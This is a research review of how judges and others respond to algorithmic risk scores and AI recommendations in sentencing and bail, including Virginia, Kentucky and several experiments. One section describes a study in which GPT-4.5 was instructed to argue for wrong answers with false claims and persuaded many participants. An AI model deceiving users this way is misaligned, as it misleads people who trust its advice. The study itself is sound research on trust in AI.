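Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane University, reached a more favourable view after studying over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the same state. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, which calls the scoring software AI, reports that the software's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Defendants with such a recommendation also served nearly a month less in jail. These results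 are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's overall figures, which cover not only the people who benefited from a recommendation, as Ho's do, but also people with high scores, whose sentences grew.

Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7% if the judge incarcerated them instead. But judges may have incarcerated people about whom they had worrying private information, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac largely avoided this problem by comparing offenders at the cutoffs, and they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The difference Ho found is therefore weak evidence that the judges were wrong to overrule the tool, and it may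 partly show that they had good reasons to do so.

### Why the scores did not reduce crime in Virginia

One possible reason is that the scores predicted poorly. The Virginia score reached 0.579 for new felony convictions, on the same ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5 and CheXpert, the X-ray classifier, scored 0.85. Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* notes that people commonly regard 0.64 to 0.7 as good. Stevenson and Doleac's more flexible model, with many more inputs, reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures to the difficulty of telling apart people with similar low-level offences. The Virginia score still sorted many defendants by risk, but it is unclear how much it added to what judges already knew.

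A second reason is that judges had goals besides preventing crime. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been 15 points.

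A judge who gives a lighter sentence to a 20-year-old with a high risk score may accept the forecast and reject only the harsher sentence. Counting how often judges agree with the tool does not distinguish this decision from one made by a judge who misunderstood the score. A clearer explanation of the score would help judges who misunderstood it, but would give the others no reason to change their decisions.

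Some departures from recommended sentences are harder to justify. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap stayed the same when they adjusted for a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so a difference in the measured risk of reoffending does not explain it. Facts missing from the records might explain some of it.

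Ho found a similar pattern when the tool recommended probation. Judges rejected that recommendation more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative to incarceration and served about a month longer on average. Judges have traditionally treated women more leniently than men, but the recommendations narrowed that gap.

Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool existed. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened this racial gap across the state, although their estimates can't rule out a moderate rise in sentence length. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the low-risk label. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

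Virginia's judges responded to their tool, but judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored their sentencing instrument, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in that state. Pennsylvania's instrument was meant to help judges see which cases needed further evaluation (*Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, 2025), whereas Virginia's came with a recommended sentence. This difference may have affected how judges responded, but the two states differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it did.

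### The same score for a poor and an affluent defendant

The Virginia studies can't show how one judge would have treated two defendants who differed in a single respect. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) tested this with 340 judges who had experience of criminal sentencing. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the experiment. Each judge read one case about a man with a drug conviction and chose probation, jail or prison. In half of the cases he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other half he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the judges also received risk information, which was identical for both men and put them at medium risk. The table gives the probability of jail or prison:

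| | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information made incarceration about 15 percentage points more likely for the poor defendant and about 15 points less likely for the affluent one. The average likelihood across the two hardly changed, so an experiment that used only one kind of defendant, or reported only the average, would not have shown that the effect depended on the defendant's wealth.

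Seeing the same risk score for both men reversed which one judges treated more harshly. If judges had simply blended the score with their own estimates of risk, it should have brought their treatment of the two men closer together. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the information shifted judges' attention from blame to risk, and that judges saw poverty as partly excusing the crime but also as making another one more likely. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment varied only wealth and risk information, so it did not test the judges' reasoning directly.

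With about 85 judges in each group, each percentage could be off by around 10 points by chance. The researchers chose a borderline case where either probation or incarceration was possible. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges see much more of the defendant. The result is therefore better evidence that a score can change the meaning of other facts than of how often this happens.

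### A sentence from a judge or an AI

Unlike a score, a proposed sentence gives the judge an answer. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested whether people follow a proposed sentence more readily when it comes from a human judge than from an AI. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 members of the Japanese public. In Japan, lay people and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together.

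Every participant saw two conflicting proposals. For half the participants, the judge proposed prison and the AI proposed a suspended sentence, and for the other half the roles were reversed. The instructions described the judge as very experienced and the AI as having learned from a great deal of case law, and stated that both had the same information.

The researchers also varied the crime. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her sleeping husband, either to escape his regular violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge when a case had mitigating circumstances, because weighing them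 seems to require human understanding.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 787 | 860 |
| Average answer with mitigating circumstances | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Average answer without them | 5.20 | 5.98 |
| Difference made by who proposed prison | about 0.05 | about 0.2 |

The last row is calculated from the published test statistics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and mitigating circumstances did not change the result. Given the sample sizes, a true difference of much more than half a point is unlikely. By contrast, the facts of the crime moved answers by about two points.

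Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but it is equally consistent with no deference to either. If the two proposals shifted participants' judgments by the same amount in opposite directions, the averages would be the same as if everyone had ignored both. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group that saw no proposal, or groups that saw only one, and the experiments had neither. They therefore show that the source made little difference, but not how much a proposed sentence influences people.

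The main analysis excludes the more than half of participants who failed at least one of three questions about the case. The remaining participants had read the story closely, which may have made the facts seem especially important. Results were also less uniform in an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues on a robbery and killing, which Watamura and colleagues describe. Participants deferred to sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but deferred more to the experts when the request was for a heavier sentence.

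### Predictions of the usual sentence

A lawyer negotiating a plea bargain needs to know what sentence the client would otherwise face. If the prosecutor offers 12 months and similar cases usually end in 6 to 9, the lawyer has a reason to refuse. Experienced lawyers estimate such figures from their own cases, and these estimates can be wrong. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) reproduced an email in which a University of Pennsylvania law professor invited a public defender's office to test software that estimated the range of likely outcomes for a client. He had found large disparities in defenders' results, mostly due to plea bargaining, and hoped that better information would reduce them.

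*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment, probably a later stage of the same project, in which public defenders received software that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentences.

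Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to several obstacles to using the software. Defenders had settled ways of working and doubted that the software would help enough to justify changing them. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate than their intuition. Like the radiologists who knew the patient's history, these defenders could in principle have used their private information to improve on the prediction, so having it was a good reason to adjust the prediction but a poor reason to ignore it.

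The software's design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust. One difficulty is inherent in predicting sentences from past cases. If judges have given Black defendants longer sentences, an accurate forecast will be higher for a Black client. A defender who treats that forecast as a fair sentence may accept a worse deal, and showing the forecast will then help preserve the disparity. Removing the racial difference would make the forecast less accurate about the sentence the client faces.

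The experiment does not establish whether such predictions improve plea bargains, since hardly anyone used them. It does show that people's stated interest in a tool, and even the tool's superior accuracy, do not reliably predict whether they will open it. Experiments that show every participant a recommendation do not test whether people would choose to open it, so they may overstate how much the same information would change decisions at work.

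### The cost of a sentence

Judges and prosecutors do not pay for the prison terms they impose or request. Eyal Aharoni, a psychologist at Georgia State University, and his colleagues have studied whether telling people the cost of imprisonment changes the sentences they choose. None of the experiments described here included an AI recommendation, so they show how cost information affects sentences but not how it affects reliance on AI.

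Aharoni and colleagues (2020) first studied lay people, who recommended sentences about 28% shorter for a juvenile offender when they were told the direct cost of incarceration. Information about the benefits to public safety had no effect. In a second experiment, 301 participants listed costs, benefits or unrelated words themselves. Again, only the costs reduced sentences, even though participants had received no new facts. Science Trends' *Transparency About The Costs Of Incarceration Mitigates Sentencing Attitudes* describes a related comparison, in which people who saw no cost information chose the same sentences as people for whom cost was no object. Both results suggest that people care about the costs but forget them unless reminded.

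In *Correctional "Free Lunch"?*, Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and Brosnan (2021) gave a drug-dealing case to 178 American prosecutors. One group read that prison would cost the county $30,000 to $35,000 a year, another read that it would save the same amount through reduced crime, and a third read neither statement. On average, prosecutors recommended 2.81 years in prison after reading about the cost, 4.00 after reading about the saving and 3.69 after reading neither. Three-quarters of the prosecutors said that judges should not consider monetary costs, but the effect persisted among those who did not support considering them. Only 4.5% of all the prosecutors mentioned cost when explaining their recommendations.

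This evidence is only suggestive. The difference between 2.81 and 3.69 years barely reached statistical significance. The researchers also dropped nine people who could not recall the dollar amount, which could have removed inattentive people from the two groups that saw an amount but not from the third.

In *Nudges for Judges* (2022), Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues gave 87 state judges in Minnesota an armed robbery case to sentence, with a guideline range of 58 to 81 months. Half of the judges read that prison would burden taxpayers and the man's family, make him less employable and raise the odds that he would commit other serious crimes. Their sentences averaged 61.6 months, compared with 65.2 months for the other judges, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Rachlinski and colleagues, in which judges who saw the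 financial cost of prison gave sentences about 30% shorter in a rape case.

The Minnesota list covered costs and ended with a prediction about reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite for nonviolent offenders near the cutoff in Virginia. The robber's case may differ, but the judges received no evidence for the prediction. A disclosure can shorten sentences even if part of it is false, so shorter sentences do not show that the disclosure improved sentencing.

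If a court showed costs beside an AI recommendation, the effect on agreement would probably depend on what the AI recommended. A judge might become more willing to accept a recommendation of probation and to reject one of prison, without trusting the AI any more or less. This prediction follows from the direction of the results in the cost experiments, but none of them tested it.

### Anchors, norms and cover

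Suppose a judge is leaning towards 12 months, sees a figure of 6 months and imposes 9. The weight of advice is 0.5, but the figure could have worked in at least three ways:

- as an anchor, a number that pulls a judgement towards it simply because the person has it in mind, whether or not it is informative;
- as a norm, which tells the judge what colleagues usually do or what the system expects;
- as cover, which lets the judge choose a sentence that he or she already preferred and point to the figure if the decision goes badly.

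A recommended sentence may influence a judge as a norm, as an anchor, or as cover against criticism, and these influences call for different disclosures. Explaining where the figure came from should change how strongly judges treat it as a norm, but may do little to reduce anchoring. Making the figure public should matter most when judges use it as cover. A court that wants to prevent anchoring might ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see the figure.

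The cutoffs in Virginia make it possible to separate the influence of the recommendation from the influence of the risk itself. Albright does something similar with Kentucky bail decisions, where the recommendations changed while the predictions stayed the same. Neither comparison shows why recommendations influence decisions.

In Virginia, the guidelines allowed sex offenders' risk scores only to raise the recommended sentence range, but incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall after the scores were introduced. In interviews, many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have made leniency safer for judges, which Stevenson and Doleac call the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whom political attack ads made notorious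 in the 1980s. They also consider whether the scores convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no rate of reoffending.

The prosecutors' experiment helps rule out one simple form of anchoring. The cost and the saving were the same dollar amount, yet recommendations differed by more than a year, so the number alone can't explain the result. However, a proposed sentence in months might have a different effect from a dollar amount.

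*Algorithms and Legal Decisions* (Ramos Maqueda, 2025) describes the most direct test of cover, an experiment designed with the Czech public prosecutor's office. Prosecutors recommend sentences in two theft cases. One group sees no risk score, another sees a score that only the prosecutor can see, and a third sees the same score but learns that the judge can see it too. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the score itself, and comparing the last two would show the effect of knowing that the judge can also see it.

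Cover may not fully explain that second difference, because a prosecutor who knows that the judge has the score may ask for a sentence the judge is likely to accept. The design partly accounts for this by also having prosecutors predict the judge's decision. Only 200 to 250 responses are expected from 1,330 invitations, so the experiment could miss any effect that isn't large. Its January 2025 registration contains no results.

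Because the Czech prosecutors see a risk score rather than a sentence, the experiment also can't distinguish the effect of an anchor from that of a norm. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same number of months, telling some that it is the usual sentence and others that a computer drew it at random. If the random number changed sentences as much, the figure would be working as an anchor.

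## Information about outcomes

Courts can compare a forecast of re-arrest with what the defendant later did, but they can't check a proposed sentence this way. A judge who sees these outcomes could learn the base rate of re-arrest and how often the AI's predictions and the judge's own are right.

### What outcomes can teach

The 50 Broward County defendants in the bail experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are a convenient example. The researchers' published list of cases shows how often their program was right:

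| | Cases | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Program predicted a new crime | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Program predicted no new crime | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Driving charges | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| Battery charges | 12 | 7 (58%) |

(The paper's text mentions 18 predictions of a new crime, but the list contains 16.)

Of the 50 defendants, 24 reoffended, a base rate of 48%. The program predicted a new crime for only 16 people, so it had to miss at least 8 of the 24 who reoffended, and it missed 12.

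People also learn their own accuracy from outcomes. Without the program's help, participants were right about 60% of the time. Someone that accurate should follow all of the program's predictions if they can't tell the good ones from the bad. To beat the 68% accuracy they would get that way, they have to find cases in which their own judgement is more reliable than the program's.

Accuracy by type of case can help decision-makers see which cases need more thought. Someone who noticed that accuracy was lower for battery charges than for driving charges might think harder about the battery cases. But each type may include only a few cases, and a gap like this can easily arise by chance, especially if a person looks for one after seeing the outcomes. Even overall accuracy takes a long time to learn. After 50 outcomes, an estimate of 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and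 narrowing it to 5 points takes more than 300 outcomes.

### Why judges learn little from outcomes

Psychologists call a learning environment "kind" if people promptly see the result of each judgement, and "wicked" if they see it late or never. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) classifies most criminal justice settings as wicked. Judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released on bail.

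When judges do learn what happened after they released a defendant, it is often because police have arrested him again and prosecutors have brought him back to court. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that the same judge is more likely to see him if the court assigns cases by name or address. By then, the judge may have forgotten the AI's score. The judge's decision can also affect the outcome. If the judge orders supervision and it prevents a crime that the AI predicted, the prediction looks wrong even though it was sound.

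Jailing defendants adds the selective labels problem, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. Suppose a judge handles the 50 defendants above, and we know from their records what each would do if released. The judge releases all 34 for whom the program predicts no new crime. Of the other 16, the judge jails 12 and releases 4 because of private information suggesting that they are safer than predicted. The information is good, and three of the four commit no new crime.

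| Outcomes that the judge sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All 50 defendants, which is impossible in practice | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| All 38 released defendants | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| The 4 defendants released despite a predicted crime | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Only the 13 released defendants who reoffend | 1 of 13 (8%) |

The program's predictions of a new crime were right for 12 of 16 defendants, but the judge released only 4 of them and saw the prediction come true for 1. The judge used private information to release the defendants for whom the program was most likely to be wrong, so the better that information is, the less accurate the program appears. A judge who treats 25% as the program's overall accuracy may start releasing defendants about whom there is no reassuring information.

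A judge who hears only about new crimes gets a different wrong impression. In 12 of those 13 cases, the program had predicted no new crime, so the program seems nearly always wrong and far too lenient. Complete records on released defendants would correct this impression, but not the one about predicted crimes. A judge who responds by jailing more people will also see fewer outcomes in future.

### Bail predictions with and without feedback

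Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether immediate, complete outcome feedback changes reliance. Their first study, which gave no feedback, was the baseline. The participants were 103 Americans from an online platform, about three-quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. They judged each of the 50 cases before and after seeing the program's prediction.

Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), 340 of them to match the program's answer. They had initially disagreed with the program 1,458 times, so they switched to its answer in 23% of those cases. Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, but accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. Because the predictions were yes-or-no, each change either corrected a mistake or created one, so the gain in accuracy implies about 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes.

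The researchers concluded that predictions of no new crime influenced participants more than predictions of a new crime, because participants changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the former and 5.7% of cases with the latter. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for variation between cases. It also partly reflects how often participants had a reason to change, since they initially disagreed with 1,149 predictions of no new crime and only 309 predictions of a new crime. The published counts imply that when participants initially disagreed, they switched more often for predictions of a new crime (28%) than for predictions of no new crime (22%).

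Even without feedback, participants showed some discernment, departing from the program more often when a defendant's COMPAS score, which they never saw, was near the middle of the scale. They also became about one point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the program agreed with them. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the participant and the program rely on the same criminal record.

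The second study recruited 100 new participants and told them after every case whether the defendant had in fact reoffended. It had five versions, with 20 people in each:

- the cases came in random order;
- the program was right in 16 of the first 20 cases;
- the program was right in only 8 of the first 20 cases;
- the program predicted no new crime in 16 of the first 20 cases;
- the program predicted a new crime in 12 of the first 20 cases.

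The researchers expected feedback to increase reliance, and good early advice to increase it further. They found no significant effect of feedback or of the order of cases on how often participants changed their predictions. The result was the same when they analysed the first 20 cases and the last 30 separately.

### What groups of 20 can show

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't publish the estimates from the second study, but the third study also compared groups of 20 with the same baseline, and its standard error was 1.9 percentage points. With that precision, an estimated effect of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to 3.7 points in either direction, so feedback could have raised or lowered the 7.6% rate of changes by almost half without producing a significant result. To have a good chance of being detected, an effect would have to be about 5 points, and a difference between two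 orders of cases, with 20 people in each group, would have to be about 7 points.

Participants also learned little from the feedback about the program's overall accuracy. They already knew that it was right for 68% of defendants, and it was right in exactly 68% of the 50 cases. This explanation fits the group that began with mostly bad advice less well, because its members saw the program fail in 12 of the first 20 cases. If these early failures had sharply reduced their reliance, the effect might have been visible even in a group of 20 participants.

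The number of changes also can't show whether people accepted better advice, and the paper reports accuracy for the first and third studies but not the second. The second study is therefore evidence against a large effect on how much people rely on the program, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they rely on it appropriately.

### Paying for accuracy or agreement

Judges have more at stake than online participants, so the third study added money. Another 100 people, again in groups of 20, made the same predictions without outcome feedback under one of five payment schemes:

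| Payment for each final answer | Predictions changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (first study) | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| 20p if right, −20p if wrong | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| 20p if right, −50p for wrongly predicting a crime, −10p for missing one | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| 20p if right, −10p for wrongly predicting a crime, −50p for missing one | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| 10p for agreeing with the program, 50p for departing correctly, −20p for departing wrongly | 13.8% | 61.3% |
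| 10p for agreeing with the program, 20p for departing correctly, −50p for departing wrongly | 15.5% | 64.5% |

Paying for accuracy did not measurably change reliance. The unequal penalties did change the predictions participants made before seeing the program's. They predicted new crimes 6.8 percentage points less often when wrongly predicting one carried the larger penalty, and 10.9 points more often when missing one did. So they understood the payments, but the payments didn't help them work out which advice to follow. A bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference to the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment either.

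Paying people to agree with the program roughly doubled the number of changes. The two agreement schemes should have encouraged different behaviour, because departing from the program pays off only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 43% under the first scheme and 86% under the second. Participants responded almost equally to both, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with two groups of 20. The 64.5% accuracy under the second scheme is the highest in the table, but a gain of about three points could be due to chance in a group this small.

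### Base rates and feedback without AI advice

Lin and colleagues ran much larger experiments, in which 645 online participants made 32,250 predictions. No participant saw an algorithm's output, so the experiments measured how well people predict reoffending, not how they rely on AI. The researchers calculated the algorithms' accuracy separately and compared it with the participants'.

Lin and colleagues were responding to an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which lay people predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Participants in that experiment got immediate feedback and saw only a few relevant facts about each defendant, and almost half of the defendants were re-arrested. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions. They also asked participants for probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest.

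| | Any re-arrest | Re-arrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Accuracy of people without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Accuracy of people with feedback, last 10 of 50 cases | 64% | 83% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Accuracy of always predicting no re-arrest | 52% | 89% |

When people predicted re-arrest for any crime, feedback made little difference and they nearly matched COMPAS. When they predicted violent re-arrest, those without feedback did far worse than someone who always predicted "no". They were wrong in 40 of every 100 cases. At most 11 of those errors could be missed re-arrests, so at least 29 were wrong predictions that someone would be re-arrested for a violent crime.

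The researchers had told all participants the base rate and repeated it throughout. People often give base rates too little weight, which psychologists call base rate neglect. Participants who saw the outcome of each case gradually became less likely to predict re-arrest, so seeing outcomes corrected their predictions much more than reading the base rate did. Someone who overestimates violence this much might also reject an AI's accurate low-risk predictions, but the experiment did not test this.

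The 83% figure doesn't show that feedback helped people identify the dangerous defendants, because a person can reach 89% by learning to say "no" every time. To measure how well people distinguish defendants, researchers have to look at how people rank them by risk. Lin and colleagues did this only for participants without feedback, because feedback changed how people used the probability scale during the experiment. Lin and colleagues suspect that judges' rankings would be harder to improve than their overall level of caution.

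To test richer information, the researchers used records from two groups of offenders whom officials had assessed with another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. Some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests. Others saw age, sex and a one-sentence description of each of ten risk factors, such as work and drug use. The longer descriptions barely changed people's accuracy or their rankings of offenders, but a statistical model ranked offenders better with the extra facts.

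In the group with a 9% base rate, participants who saw the longer descriptions rated 58% of the offenders who later returned to prison or jail among the riskiest half. The figure was 74% for the existing tool and 80% for the researchers' model, and would be 50% for a random half. The additional facts were informative, but participants couldn't use them well without help.

Lin and colleagues suggest that courts record judges' own estimates of risk and regularly report the outcomes to them. Judges could then compare the defendants they considered high-risk with those people's later records, which might correct a general tendency to overestimate risk. At the bail stage, however, the reports would still lack outcomes for jailed defendants, so they could mislead judges as in the example of the 50 cases.

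### Feedback on advice from language models

People might overlook a language model's poor record more easily because it can defend its recommendations in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false claims.

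The third experiment gives the clearest test because it randomized feedback. On the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with high confidence. The table shows how often participants gave up their correct answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer.

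| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |

Without feedback, participants did not respond to the assistant's record. With feedback, they resisted an assistant that had always been wrong, but were much more willing to accept a false answer from one that had always been right. Average acceptance of false answers across the two kinds of assistant was 43% without feedback and 44% with it. Participants learned from feedback how far to trust the assistant in general, then applied that trust to an answer they should have rejected.

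The first experiment, in which all 123 participants received feedback, supports the same conclusion. The last question was one that each participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant answered it correctly for roughly half of them. Participants accepted the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was correct and 82% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy on this question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

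Participants without feedback had some ability to recognise bad arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, where they mostly felt confident, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the false ones. But rejecting a false answer did not make them trust the assistant less on the last question. They seem to have needed the researchers to confirm that the assistant had been wrong before they trusted it less.

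In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, either GPT-5 or another participant gave the advice. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question if it had been right on all four earlier ones, compared with 55% if it had been right on two of them. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively, which is not a significant difference. A good record may therefore increase trust in an AI more than trust in a person.

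These experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. Few real assistants are wrong every time, and four questions give people little experience with an assistant. When a tool is usually right, trusting it more in general can help people make more correct decisions, even though they also accept more of its mistakes. The feedback was also clearer than people usually get. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or career advice often arrive late and depend on many other things, and that some personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

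### Learning which answers to reject

People may not update their view of an AI even when they receive feedback on its answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials.

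An unchanged rating can still be reasonable. The researchers compared the ratings with a Bayesian benchmark:

new belief = (S × initial belief + number of correct answers) / (S + number of answers)

Here S measures how firmly the person holds the initial belief, expressed as a number of earlier observations. With an initial belief of 70% and an S of 10, one correct answer should raise the belief to 72.7%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 63.6%. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by less than three points, so Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged rating doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. Everyone in the experiment received feedback, so the results can't show whether feedback improved reliance.

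*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people learned much better when a visible cue indicated which answers were likely to be wrong. The study showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours were in fact equally common and the AI was right half the time, so only its stated confidence could help participants tell when it was right.

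When high confidence meant that the AI was usually right, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first 10 trials to 86% in the last 10. They accepted 90% of the AI's correct answers, up from 72%, and 18% of its wrong ones, down from 48%. Their reliance became more appropriate, and a general rise or fall in trust could not have produced both changes.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two quantities:

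log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

In the model, b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to the AI's confidence. After each answer, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. Changing b makes the person accept more or fewer answers of every kind. People become better at telling right answers from wrong ones through changes in w, which let them treat confident and unconfident answers differently.

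The researchers also reversed the cue for one group, so that the AI was usually right when it stated low confidence. Average accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants hadn't learned the pattern by the later trials. The experiment had no group without feedback, but practice alone could hardly explain this group's gain, because participants could learn only from the outcomes that low confidence meant the AI was usually right.

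A summary of past performance may not have the same effect as seeing outcomes one by one. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's past performance made them slightly worse at matching their reliance to whether it was correct, although the change was not statistically significant.

The dot task was also much easier to learn than bail prediction. Someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly could have told whether its answers were right 97% of the time. Participants in the second bail study had no confidence figure. Their best clues to the program's mistakes were patterns such as the one in the battery cases, which they would have had to notice among 50 defendants with many different charges.

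## A recommended action beside the risk score

Past outcomes can show how often defendants labelled "moderate risk" miss court or are arrested again, but whether a judge should release them also depends on which mistakes matter more. A recommended action, such as "release without money bail", includes that value judgement, and a judge who follows it may get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The recommendation can therefore change decisions even when it adds no new information about the defendant.

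### From a risk to an action

Suppose a court puts the cost of a needless detention at 10 points and the cost of a crime by a released defendant at 30. If the risk of a new crime is p, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of 30p, and detaining him has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The two are equal at:

cut-off = cost of needless detention / (cost of needless detention + cost of crime on release) = 10 / 40 = 25%

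The court should release defendants whose predicted risk is below 25% and detain those above it. If it considered a needless detention as bad as a crime, the cut-off would be 50%, even though the defendants' predicted risks would be the same.

Kentucky had to choose such a cut-off in 2011. Its courts used the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions that gives each defendant between 0 and 24 points. A defendant with 0 to 5 points counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The young man arrested for shoplifting in the earlier example would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for the misdemeanour conviction, which makes him a moderate risk with 11 points. If court staff could not verify his address or his means of support, he would get 3 more points and become a high risk.

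State legislators, who wanted fewer people in custody, recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14 points. That covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. The same scores could be used with either cut-off, so choosing 14 was a policy decision.

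### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Kentucky's judges set bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge, who decided within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points.

The new law took effect on 8 June 2011 and did not change how the scores were calculated. It recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Officers now had to mention the risk level. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

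Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommended action from that of the score. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. She excluded those offences because this would have changed the mix of defendants.

She first compared defendants who became eligible for the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. Judges had previously chosen release without money bail in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk cases, an increase of about 50%.

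Her other comparison looks only at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points has nearly the same record as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets the recommendation. The two also differ in other ways. The judge hears "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and people just above the cut-off are more likely to have a felony conviction. Because these differences existed before the law, Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one:

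| Period | Extra chance of release without money bail just below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

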